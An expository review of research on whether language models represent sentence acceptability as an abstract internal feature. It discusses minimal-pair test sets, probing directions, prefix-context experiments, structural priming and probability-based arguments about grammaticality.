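# Do language models represent sentence acceptability as an abstract internal feature?

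## What is acceptability, and what would count as an internal feature for it?

In linguistics, acceptability is how natural or well-formed a sentence seems to speakers of the language. English speakers notice at once that "The cats annoys Tim" and "The truck has ever tipped over" sound wrong, even though most could not state the rules these sentences break. The two mistakes have little in common. In the first, the subject is plural but the verb is singular. In the second, "ever" needs a "not", an "only" or something similar, and the sentence has none.

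A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it. Such models write fluent English, so training must give them something that functions as a grammar, but its form is less clear. A model might compute one general signal that separates good sentences from bad ones, whatever the fault. It might instead have one mechanism for verb agreement and another for the use of "ever", or only very good statistics about which words follow which. The conjecture of a general signal goes back to 2023, when Koustuv Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier sentences in a text change a model's preferences. Judging this conjecture requires careful definitions, because acceptability is closely related to grammaticality and likelihood, and an experiment can easily measure one of those instead.

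### Acceptability, grammaticality and likelihood

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, even if it is odd, rare or clumsy. Acceptability depends on how people perceive the sentence, and it comes in degrees. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) measured it by asking crowdworkers to rate the naturalness of sentences on a four-point scale from "bad" to "good", then averaging the ratings.

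Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is the standard demonstration that grammaticality and acceptability differ. Its grammar is fine, whereas the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", don't form a sentence. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, class the original as grammatical but unacceptable, because people struggle to find a coherent meaning for it. They add that context can make it more acceptable, for example if the green ideas are environmental ones that nobody is acting on.

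Memory limits can also make a grammatical sentence hard to accept. "The report the lawyer wrote vanished" is fine, but adding another clause of the same kind inside it gives "The report the lawyer the company hired wrote vanished". Linguists call this double centre-embedding. It breaks no rule, since it only repeats the step that produced the easier sentence, but the reader has to remember three subjects before reaching the first verb, and many get lost. Linguists differ on where to draw the line for acceptability. Leivada and Westergaard classify a sentence with this structure, "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", as acceptable but hard to parse. Speakers often accept such sentences with one of the verbs missing, even though the omission makes them ungrammatical.

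Conversely, ungrammatical sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" can sound acceptable. The verb should agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" is right next to the verb, and people often make this mistake and can miss it when reading. *Representing number in the real-time processing of agreement*, a study of how people read Arabic, favours the explanation that when readers reach a verb that doesn't fit, they search their memory for a noun that would match it, and here "cabinets" does. Some ungrammatical sentences sound even better. Speakers give high ratings to "More people have been to Russia than I have", although it makes no coherent comparison.

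The cabinets sentence also helps explain likelihood, the chance of meeting a sentence in real text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares this ungrammatical sentence with a grammatical one about a key so rusted that it would not fit the keyhole. The cabinets sentence is almost certainly more likely, because it is short and mundane while the other is long and peculiar.

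Linguists often blur the terms "acceptability" and "grammaticality". Leivada and Westergaard observe that studies of "acceptability judgment tasks" and of "grammaticality judgment tasks" use the same procedure. This is because linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly and instead infer it from what speakers accept. The distinction still matters here, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The 2023 conjecture concerns acceptability, whereas Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, look for a signal of grammaticality inside models.

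### Minimal pairs and three test sets

Acceptable and unacceptable sentences usually differ in many other ways too, so researchers compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences with one small difference that makes only one of them acceptable. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" have the same length, almost the same words and the same evident meaning, so if a model treats them differently, the verb ending is probably why. Marvin and Linzen (2018) built an early collection of such pairs in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* to test whether a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

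In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) define minimal pairs more strictly. The bad sentence must be a plausible failed attempt to express the good sentence's message, and it must be exactly one error away from the good sentence. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" meet both conditions. "A moons emerge" could still be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges", but the two don't form a minimal pair because they are more than one error apart.

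Three English test sets supply much of the evidence. BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) consists of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which a program generated from templates that linguists wrote. The sets fall into 12 broader violation types, which the papers call phenomena, such as errors in subject-verb agreement or the misuse of "any" and "ever". The templates sometimes produce silly sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally silly. When crowdworkers voted on a sample, the majority agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time.

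*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. It contains 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications, mostly labelled with the judgments given there. The sentences are not paired, so a score that works on CoLA has to rank good sentences above bad ones that have quite different words and topics. Despite the corpus's name, its labels lean towards grammaticality, because the compilers left out sentences that are odd only for real-world reasons, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". The labels are also noisier than BLiMP's. In a sample of 200 sentences, the majority view of five linguistics doctoral students contradicted 13% of the labels.

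*SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which launched with 33 test suites, compares how well a model predicts the critical words alone, not the whole sentence. In one suite, the critical word is the verb in sentences like "The farmer near the clerks knows many people". To pass an item, a model must assign "knows" a higher probability than "know" when the subject is "farmer", and the reverse when it is "farmers", so a model that always gives the same form a higher probability fails. But hand-written suites are small, with around 20 to 40 items per pattern according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

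### Tokens, layers and directions

A model does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, plus punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur and the product is the string probability, the probability of the whole sentence. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the string probability is 1/64. Real sentences give tiny numbers, so researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying:

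log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. In the toy case, the surprisals are 3, 1 and 2 bits, which sum to 6. Each extra token can only lower the sentence's probability, so long sentences get low probabilities even when they are acceptable. To compensate, some studies divide the summed surprisal by the number of tokens.

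A language model passes tokens through a stack of layers to produce its output probabilities. Each token first becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then revises the vector, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens, and the model computes its prediction from the last layer's output only. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in many of these studies, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states, not counting the initial vectors.

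The models at issue process text strictly from left to right, so the hidden state at "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump" cannot reflect the error at "likes". To assess a whole sentence, both Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim use the hidden state at the final token, usually the full stop.

A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. A sentence's position along the line gives it a score. Li and Kim obtain their direction by the simplest possible recipe: average the hidden states of the grammatical sentences, average those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtract:

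θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The score of a new hidden state h is then θ · h, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with class averages of (1, 2) for good sentences and (−1, −2) for bad ones. The direction is then (2, 4). A new sentence at (2, 1) scores 2×2 + 4×1 = 8 and counts as good, and one at (−3, 1) scores 2×(−3) + 4×1 = −2 and counts as bad.

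### Four requirements for an abstract feature

A feature here is a property of the text that a model's hidden states represent in a consistent form. To show that acceptability is an abstract feature, the evidence must meet four conditions.

The property must be readable from the model's hidden states alone, so that someone without the sentence or the model's predictions could still tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier fitted to hidden states. This requirement is the easiest to meet, and meeting it proves the least. With hundreds of dimensions, a classifier can find some direction that splits almost any small collection of sentences. The probe therefore has to work on new sentences and beat a control such as Li and Kim's, in which they fit the same classifier to randomly shuffled labels.

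To count as abstract, the feature must also generalise to violation types and words that were not used to fit it. A direction fitted on agreement errors like "The cats annoys Tim" might encode only a mismatch between singular and plural. If it also gives a low score to "The truck has ever tipped over", which has no number error, it must encode something more. The degree of difference between the fitting and test material matters a great deal. Success on a new one of BLiMP's 12 categories is stronger evidence than success on a new one of its 67 sets, because several sets illustrate the same rule ("that chairs" in one, "those chair" in another).

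To count as an acceptability feature, a signal must not reduce to a property that merely correlates with acceptability, even if it generalises widely. Unacceptable sentences tend to be improbable, and researchers who assemble test sentences can unintentionally introduce differences in length, word frequency or plausibility. Sentences where acceptability diverges from these properties help distinguish between the possible signals, because each signal should rank them differently.

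| Sentence | Grammaticality signal | Acceptability signal | Likelihood signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | high | low or middling | low, at least before it became famous |
| The report the lawyer the company hired wrote vanished | high | low | low |
| The key to the cabinets are on the table | low | middling | fairly high |
| More people have been to Russia than I have | low | high | unclear |

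Chomsky's sentence is now a poor test item because linguists have quoted it so often that a model may have memorised it. An experimenter would need new nonsense sentences of the same type. As the table shows, the requirement also differs for each notion. Li and Kim reason that a grammaticality signal should not extend to correlated properties such as plausibility. An acceptability signal should respond somewhat to plausibility, because human speakers do. But a signal that measured only plausibility or likelihood would not count as an acceptability signal.

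Finally, changing the signal must change what the model does. A direction in hidden states could track acceptability and still be a by-product that no later layer uses. To find out, researchers alter a hidden state partway through the computation, for instance by adding a multiple of the direction to it, and check whether the model's predictions shift. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* uses the same logic to study narrower mechanisms, manipulating selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and rescoring the model on grammatical tests. Any large enough change to a hidden state will disrupt the model somehow, so the effect has to be specific, altering the choice between "annoy" and "annoys" while leaving, say, factual recall mostly intact.

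### Four explanations to separate

If a model usually gives acceptable sentences higher probability than unacceptable ones, and its hidden states differ between the two, there are at least four possible explanations.

On the first account, the model has a general acceptability feature. The distinctive prediction is that a direction researchers fit on some violation types should also separate good from bad sentences for a violation type left out of the fitting, even when the good and bad sentences are equally probable.

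Alternatively, the model may have a separate detector for each violation type. A direction learned from agreement errors would then do no better than chance at identifying sentences with a misplaced "ever". A probe fit on many violation types at once cannot rule this out, because it could succeed by adding up the outputs of unrelated detectors. Both accounts could be partly right if separate detectors in early layers feed a common signal in later ones. Transfer between violation types should then fail in the early layers and succeed in the later ones.

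Perhaps the most obvious deflationary account is that an acceptability probe only reads out likelihood. The hidden state at the full stop may carry traces of how predictable the sentence was, and the probe may pick these up. Sentence pairs in which probability and grammar conflict can test this account. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". "Cordelia" is a rare name and "he" is a very common word, so a model may well give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. If it does, a likelihood readout will also score that sentence higher, but a grammaticality or acceptability signal should not.

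The last account, copying of patterns from the context, applies to experiments in which other sentences come before the test pair. A model that has just processed several sentences with agreement errors may assign a higher probability to another such error, because continuing a pattern is usually a good way to predict text. This does not require a representation of acceptability. If the model is only copying, preceding errors should matter when they are of the same type as the error in the test pair, and should have little or no effect when they are of a different type. If it has a general acceptability feature, both types should have some effect.

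## Do models pick up the acceptability of the text that comes before a sentence?

The conjecture that models have a general acceptability feature began as an interpretation of some results from an experiment on context. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) worried that a model's scores on isolated sentences might misrepresent how it treats the same sentences in running text. BLiMP sentences have 4 to 30 tokens, whereas models learn from stretches of roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens that usually contain many sentences.

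### The prefix experiment

The researchers put the same block of text, the prefix, in front of both sentences of a pair. With the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", the model passes if

log P("The cats annoy Tim" | prefix) > log P("The cats annoys Tim" | prefix)

where the bar means "given". The prefix is identical on both sides, so its own probability cancels out and only its effect on the pair remains. The result for each kind of prefix is a change in accuracy: the share of pairs the model passes with the prefix, minus the share it passes without one. A model that falls from 85% to 70% has a change of −15 points.

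A matched prefix consists of sentences from the same test set as the pair. For an agreement pair, an acceptable prefix might contain sentences like "The boys know Sue", and an unacceptable one sentences like "The boys knows Sue". A mismatched prefix consists of sentences from other test sets. An unacceptable one might include "The truck has ever tipped over". As a control, the researchers also used unrelated text from Wikipedia. They kept adding sentences until the input reached about 1,000 tokens, close to the models' limit of 1,024. They tested the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and five sizes of Meta's OPT model, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

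| Sentences before the test pair | Change in accuracy on BLiMP with long prefixes |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, matched | up by 15 points or more |
| Acceptable, mismatched | up by 5 points at most |
| Unacceptable, matched | down by 50 to 80 points |
| Unacceptable, mismatched | down by 20 points at most |
| Wikipedia | no significant change |

A long run of matched errors pushes accuracy far below the 50% expected by chance, so the models systematically assign the bad sentence a higher probability. The worst case was a BLiMP set on how "only" licenses words like "ever". The largest OPT model's accuracy fell by 96 points there, so it must have been at least 96% without a prefix and at most 4% with one.

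Unacceptable prefixes hurt larger models more, while acceptable prefixes helped models of all sizes about equally. SyntaxGym, which scores only the critical words, gave the same overall pattern. On both test sets and in every model, the effect of a prefix's acceptability depended on the prefix's length and on whether it matched the pair.

Sinha and colleagues use the term "acceptability" throughout, but BLiMP's errors are grammatical, and both sentences in a pair are equally plausible. The experiment therefore can't show whether models respond to acceptability in general or only to grammaticality.

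### Two versions of the claim

The conjecture appears in the December 2022 preprint, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), which has the same title and calls matched and mismatched prefixes "in-domain" and "out-of-domain". The authors note that models tend to prefer unacceptable sentences after unacceptable prefixes, and much more so when the errors are all of one kind. They write that this supports the conjecture that models are "sensitive to the abstract 'acceptability' feature that is emergent in their input". In the discussion section they repeat the idea more loosely, giving acceptability as one example of the abstract features that models respond to.

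This wording describes a feature of the input, not of the network. A model that responds to the acceptability of earlier sentences must compute something about them, but Sinha and colleagues measured only output probabilities, so their results don't show whether the model computes a single measure of how well-formed the text has been so far or several unrelated quantities.

The main text of the July 2023 version no longer contains the sentence about the conjecture. Sinha and colleagues now write that models are sensitive to "latent syntactic features" and to the similarity between the context and the test sentence. They attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. They keep part of the older idea, since they still take the reversal after matched errors to demonstrate how well models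 capture acceptability as a linguistic feature.

The newer wording fits the results better because most of the effect depends on the prefix and the pair sharing a violation type, as pattern copying predicts. The loss is smaller, up to 20 points, when the violation types differ, but that loss is better evidence for a general acceptability feature.

### Why tracking errors would help prediction

Errors cluster in real text. A hasty forum post may contain many errors and an edited article hardly any, so after one error, a model would predict the rest of the text better if it assigned a higher probability to further errors. A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this probability should rise.

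Suppose that 5% of texts are careless and that 30% of the sentences in them are faulty, against 1% in careful texts. At the start of an unknown text, the chance that a sentence is faulty is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 2.45%. If the first sentence is indeed faulty, there are two ways this could have come about. The text is careless and the sentence faulty with probability 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or the text is careful and the sentence faulty with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The chance that the text is careless is now

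0.015 / (0.015 + 0.0095) ≈ 61%

Each further faulty sentence multiplies the first term by 0.30 and the second by only 0.01.

| Faulty sentences so far, with no good ones | Chance that the text is careless | Chance that the next sentence is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 61% | 19% |
| 2 | 98% | 29% |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 30% |

Good sentences are much less informative than faulty ones, because both kinds of text consist mostly of good sentences. Ten good sentences in a row lower the chance of a fault in the next one only from 2.45% to about 1.05%. A model that tracked errors in this way should therefore react more to unacceptable mismatched prefixes than to acceptable ones, and hardly at all to ordinary Wikipedia text. Sinha and colleagues found this asymmetry. Acceptable matched prefixes raised accuracy by at least 15 points, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain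 why acceptable mismatched prefixes helped so little.

The general expectation of errors could also explain the size of the mismatched effect, because it would weaken the model's preference for good sentences without reversing it. At the start of the text, the odds favour a good sentence over a faulty one by about 40 to 1. After three faulty sentences, the odds are only about 2.3 to 1. Accuracy should then fall only on pairs where something else, such as a rare word in the good sentence, already favours the faulty sentence by a factor between 2.3 and 40.

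Now suppose the model keeps a separate error rate for each violation type. Three agreement errors would make it nearly certain that the writer is careless about agreement, but the expected rate of misplaced "ever" would stay at 2.45%, so mismatched prefixes would have no effect.

Separate rates can also explain the reversal after matched errors, which a general error rate of 30% cannot. Some texts, such as those written in dialect, use a non-standard form almost all the time. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses a particular non-standard form in 95% of the places where it could occur, and other texts use it in 1%. Three instances in a row then raise the chance of a fourth to about 95%, so the model should prefer the "bad" sentence by 19 to 1.

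A model can do both kinds of tracking at once, and the published figures seem to reflect a mixture of a large effect specific to the violation type and a small effect that carries over to other types.

### How much the mismatched effect can show

The comparison behind the small effect is well controlled, because the acceptable and unacceptable mismatched prefixes come from minimal pairs and so have nearly the same words, lengths and topics. If the unacceptable prefixes hurt and the acceptable ones help slightly, the difference must be connected with the errors.

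Some of the "mismatched" sentences may illustrate the same violation type as the test pair. Sinha and colleagues drew them from any set other than the pair's own, and BLiMP's 67 sets cover only 12 violation types. If they sampled the other sets evenly, an average of at least about 7% of the mismatched sentences would share the test pair's violation type. At ten tokens per sentence, a 1,000-token prefix would contain about seven of them, and in the calculation above, three consecutive faulty sentences were enough for near certainty. A model that tracks only a separate error rate for each violation type might therefore show a small mismatched effect. A stricter experiment would exclude all sets of the same violation type from the prefix.

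The effect could also come from likelihood, without a general acceptability feature. Faulty sentences tend to be improbable, so the model predicts a long series of them badly. If it responds by making its later predictions less sharp, it will lose some of its preference for good sentences, whatever kind of errors came before. In that case it would be tracking its own surprisal rather than acceptability. Output probabilities alone can't distinguish the two, which is a reason to vary the context and examine hidden states in the same experiment.

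The Wikipedia control shows that length alone does no harm, but it doesn't settle whether models have a general acceptability feature either. Sinha and colleagues assumed that all the Wikipedia sentences were acceptable and did not test a corrupted version. They say that unacceptable Wikipedia sentences might have had a small effect. If models had a general acceptability feature, we would expect such an effect, even though the sentences look nothing like BLiMP's.

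### Signs of copying

Some of the results are hard to explain by acceptability. SyntaxGym has suites that test whether a model uses "herself" correctly, and parallel suites for "himself". On one of the "herself" suites, GPT-2's accuracy fell by roughly half when the test sentences followed acceptable sentences from the three "himself" suites. It rose by 73% and 111% relative to its starting level when they followed acceptable sentences from the two other "herself" suites. Since all five prefixes were acceptable, acceptability can't explain their opposite effects, and the obvious candidate is repetition of the pronoun.

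The researchers repeated the experiment on CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group and the other is less stereotypical. They treated the less stereotypical sentence as the acceptable one. Prefixes full of stereotypes about the same kind of group, for example one defined by age or nationality, made the models favour the stereotypical sentences more. Anti-stereotypical prefixes had the opposite effect and could make a model favour the less stereotypical sentence in more than half of the pairs. Both sentences in a pair can be grammatical, so the technique appears to work for contrasts unrelated to grammar. The matched effect on BLiMP may be another case of this general ability.

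Mismatched prefixes had no significant effect on the stereotype pairs. This could slightly support the conjecture, since it may mean that different grammatical errors have something in common for the model that stereotypes about different groups do not. I give the comparison little weight because CrowS-Pairs is far smaller than BLiMP and its crowdworkers wrote noisier pairs.

A model might copy a prefix by matching the test sentence to it word by word or, more abstractly, by matching its grammatical structure. To separate these possibilities, Sinha and colleagues tested the largest OPT model on altered versions of the matched prefixes for the 20 BLiMP sets that had responded most strongly. They added an adverb, an opening phrase such as "First and foremost", or an extra clause, or they put the whole sentence inside a quotation. These additions move the important words but keep the original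 structure and any error in it. The effects shrank only a little. Averaged over prefix lengths, acceptable prefixes still produced a gain of roughly 24 to 29 points, and unacceptable ones a loss of roughly 42 to 50. The effect tended to be weaker when an alteration added more material.

The authors conclude that the models probably compare abstract structure. The test rules out copying that depends on exact positions, but not copying of short word patterns, because "First and foremost, the boys knows Sue" still has "boys" directly before "knows".

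They also checked whether similarity between the prefix and the test sentence predicts accuracy. One measure counted shared tokens, and the other counted shared grammatical relations, such as subject and object. With sentences from many sets mixed together, the correlations were below 0.05 and not significant. When each prefix came from a single other set, they rose to 0.18 for tokens and 0.11 for grammatical relations. These weak correlations are only limited evidence that similarity doesn't matter, because both analyses used only acceptable prefixes, and the single-set analysis used only mismatched ones, which change accuracy by 5 points at most. That left little variation in accuracy for similarity to predict.

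Sinha and colleagues propose that future work replace the content words in the prefixes with nonsense words such as "wug" and "dax". A prefix like "The wugs daxes the blick" would keep the agreement error while sharing almost no vocabulary with the test pair. This would be a good test of whether the matched effect is abstract. It would not by itself show a general acceptability feature, since a model could copy an abstract agreement error without representing both that error and a misplaced "ever" as unacceptable.

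### Structural priming

No one seems to have directly repeated the prefix experiment on models from 2024 or later, so the evidence for the mismatched effect comes from GPT-2 and OPT. Researchers have studied newer models for a close relative of the matched effect, structural priming, which is the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after encountering it. For example, people who have just heard "The girl gave the ball to the boy" are more likely to say "The baker gave the cake to the lady" than "The baker gave the lady the cake". Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) built a large set of test sentences, PRIME-LM, to test whether language models behave similarly.

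Both ways of describing the baker's gift are acceptable, so priming between them shows how much copying alone can shift a model's preferences.

The usual measure compares the probability of the same target sentence after two different first sentences, or primes:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 and to 7-billion-parameter models including Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral. When prime and target shared no words, only 26% to 38% of the items showed a positive effect for both structures. Shared words made priming stronger and more even across the two structures. Even a shared preposition such as "to" strengthened it considerably, although studies of people find that priming does not depend on repeating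 such words. This is a concern for the nonsense-word proposal, which would leave prepositions, articles and verb endings in place.

Priming also affects the text that models generate. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven models from the Gemma-2, Qwen3, EuroLLM and Phi-2 families a prime followed by an opening such as "The student sent the", and classified the completions by structure. All seven produced a given structure more often after a prime with that structure than after no prime or an unrelated sentence type, even when the prime and opening shared no words. The effect was generally larger when the opening reused a noun from the prime.

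Copying can therefore be quite abstract. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) even present priming as evidence of abstract grammar in multilingual models. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as evidence that a model responds to abstract properties of its context, but this is not yet evidence that acceptability is one of them.

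Priming research suggests another reason why unacceptable prefixes have such large effects. Unusual primes influence people more than common ones do, and Jumelet and colleagues found the same in models. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) uses this inverse frequency effect to test whether in-context learning works by correcting prediction errors, with larger errors producing larger adjustments. Ungrammatical sentences are usually surprising, so a model that adjusts more after surprising text would adjust strongly after "The boys knows Sue" even if it had no representation of acceptability.

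Some of this copying is visible inside the network. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) ran Llama models on series of sentences with the same verb and structure. They averaged the hidden state at the verb of the last sentence over ten such series, then added the result to the hidden state at the verb of a new sentence that had no context. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's predictions towards the structure of the original sentences for all 22 verbs, but vectors from layer 10 did not do so reliably. A hidden state can therefore carry information about which structure came before, and that information can affect later predictions. Researchers who find a direction that changes with the acceptability of the context would need to show that it doesn't just encode the specific structures in the prefix.

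### Human and model ratings in context

Context also changes people's judgements, though in a different way. Bernardy, Lappin and Lau, in *The Influence of Context on Sentence Acceptability Judgements*, found that people rate ill-formed sentences higher, and well-formed sentences slightly lower, when they see them in their original documents. This is called the compression effect because it moves ratings towards the middle of the scale.

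To find the cause, Lau and colleagues machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into four other languages and back, which gave 250 sentences of varying quality, including the originals. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the sentences alone, after the three sentences that preceded them in the original article, or after three sentences from another article. On the four-point scale, bad sentences gained an average of 0.45 points with their real context and good ones lost 0.08. Compression also occurred with random context, so the researchers attribute it mainly to the mental effort of processing extra text, which leaves less attention for the sentence being rated. Ratings across the whole range were also higher with real context than with random context.

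These results are consistent with the finding that Wikipedia prefixes leave models' accuracy unchanged. Compression brings good and bad sentences closer together but mostly preserves their order, and accuracy on minimal pairs depends only on that order. The results aren't a human version of the prefix experiment, because the context always consisted of original, untranslated sentences. The closest human parallel is work cited by Sinha and colleagues, in which people who had encountered ungrammatical sentences became more likely to produce others. That work concerns production, so it doesn't show whether a run of agreement errors would make people more tolerant of a misplaced "ever".

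In recent studies, researchers have asked models for ratings directly. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of questions changed when the researchers altered which information the preceding context foregrounded. In *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment*, Kardinata, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) gave several models cues about the setting in which a sentence would appear, and found that the shifts in ratings varied between models and subject areas. Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) used images as context in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*. The images had little if any effect on human ratings, but the models' ratings showed compression. Mental effort may cause compression in people, but its cause in models is unclear, and the similarity is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

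## Can a model's probabilities or stated judgements show whether it represents acceptability?

Sinha and colleagues used models' probabilities to infer what the models track, as most studies of grammar in language models do. Some linguists reject this inference, arguing that a language model learns only which text is likely, so its probabilities cannot reveal knowledge of grammar, let alone an internal signal for it. Other researchers have asked models whether a sentence is grammatical. Both kinds of evidence come from a model's output, and most of this evidence concerns grammaticality rather than acceptability.

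### The objection from likelihood

People can tell an unlikely sentence from an incorrect one. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that models cannot, because any judgement they make rests on likelihood. In April 2023, Katzir asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". The subject, "duck", is singular, so only "destroys" is grammatical, but GPT-4 chose "are". Katzir accepts that later models may get such examples right, but maintains that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. Slides by Katzir (2026) still list correctness versus likelihood as an architectural consideration.

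The duck example is weak evidence because "better" is ambiguous. GPT-4's objection to "destroys" was that a duck destroying something is a strange turn for the sentence to take, so its judgement may have been about sense rather than grammar. The general worry is more serious, because if a model outputs only probabilities, it is unclear what in them could mark a sentence as ungrammatical rather than merely improbable.

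In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) argue that it is a double standard to let models compare the two sentences of a minimal pair when people can judge one sentence at a time. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argue, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for one in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using BLiMP and a smaller set of their own sentences. Even the best possible cut-off for each model classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

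Leivada and colleagues also deny that models can judge acceptability, because models lack likes and dislikes. If acceptability requires a feeling about the sentence, their argument rules out the 2023 conjecture by definition. But the conjecture requires only an internal signal that correlates with people's ratings, and a model could have one without liking or disliking anything.

### Why a model that knows the grammar can fail the test

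Hu and colleagues agree that probability separates the two kinds of sentence badly, but they argue that this is what we should expect even from a model that has learned the grammar. In their account, a writer starts with a message and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a sentence s is therefore a sum over every message m that the writer might have had in mind, and over whether the writer expressed it correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

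P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

From right to left, the three factors are the probabilities that someone wants to convey the message, that they do or don't make an error, and that the result is this exact sentence.

To simplify the sum, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has one correct wording and that errors are about equally rare for all messages. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. A grammatical sentence gets nearly all its probability from the one message that it expresses correctly:

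P(good) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(message of the good sentence)

An ungrammatical sentence is not the correct wording of any message, so all its probability comes from errors. Two errors are much rarer than one, so the main contribution comes from the most probable message that is a single error away:

P(bad) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(message of the bad sentence)

Dividing the first by the second gives

P(good) / P(bad) ≈ (K / ε) × P(message of the good sentence) / P(message of the bad sentence)

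The factor K/ε is the penalty for being ungrammatical. In a true minimal pair, both sentences have the same message, so only the penalty separates them and the grammatical one is more probable. When the messages differ, the ungrammatical sentence can be more probable if its message is likely enough to offset the penalty.

Their example is a set of eight strings, made by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 assigns these three a lower surprisal on average than the other five, but it also tends to assign higher probabilities to strings with the singular "moon", so it gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

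A model with a perfect grasp of the grammar could produce this result. As an invented example, suppose that writers make an error 1% of the time and that any of the three words could be the wrong one. The penalty is then 3/0.01, or 300. Suppose also that people write about the moon 1,000 times as often as they write about several moons.

| String | Most likely origin | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|
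| The moon emerges | message about one moon, no error | 1,000 |
| The moon emerge | message about one moon, one error | 3.3 |
| The moons emerge | message about several moons, no error | 1 |

A model could give "The moon emerges" 300 times the probability of the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", yet still give "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", which is grammatical.

A one-letter difference is not enough to make a good minimal pair. Hu and colleagues include "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among their seven minimal pairs. But someone who writes "The moon emerge" most likely had one moon in mind, so the pair does not meet the researchers' requirement that the two sentences share a message.

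The same reasoning explains why no single probability cut-off separates good sentences from bad ones well. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Hu and colleagues show that if the sentences come from minimal pairs, a model that follows their formula must have an AUC above 0.5, but how far above depends on how much the messages vary in probability. Suppose that an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable and that the messages' log probabilities follow a bell curve.

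| Standard deviation of message probabilities, in powers of ten | Accuracy on minimal pairs | AUC on pooled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.60 |

The grammar is the same in every row, so changing the variety of things people write about can by itself bring the AUC close to chance.

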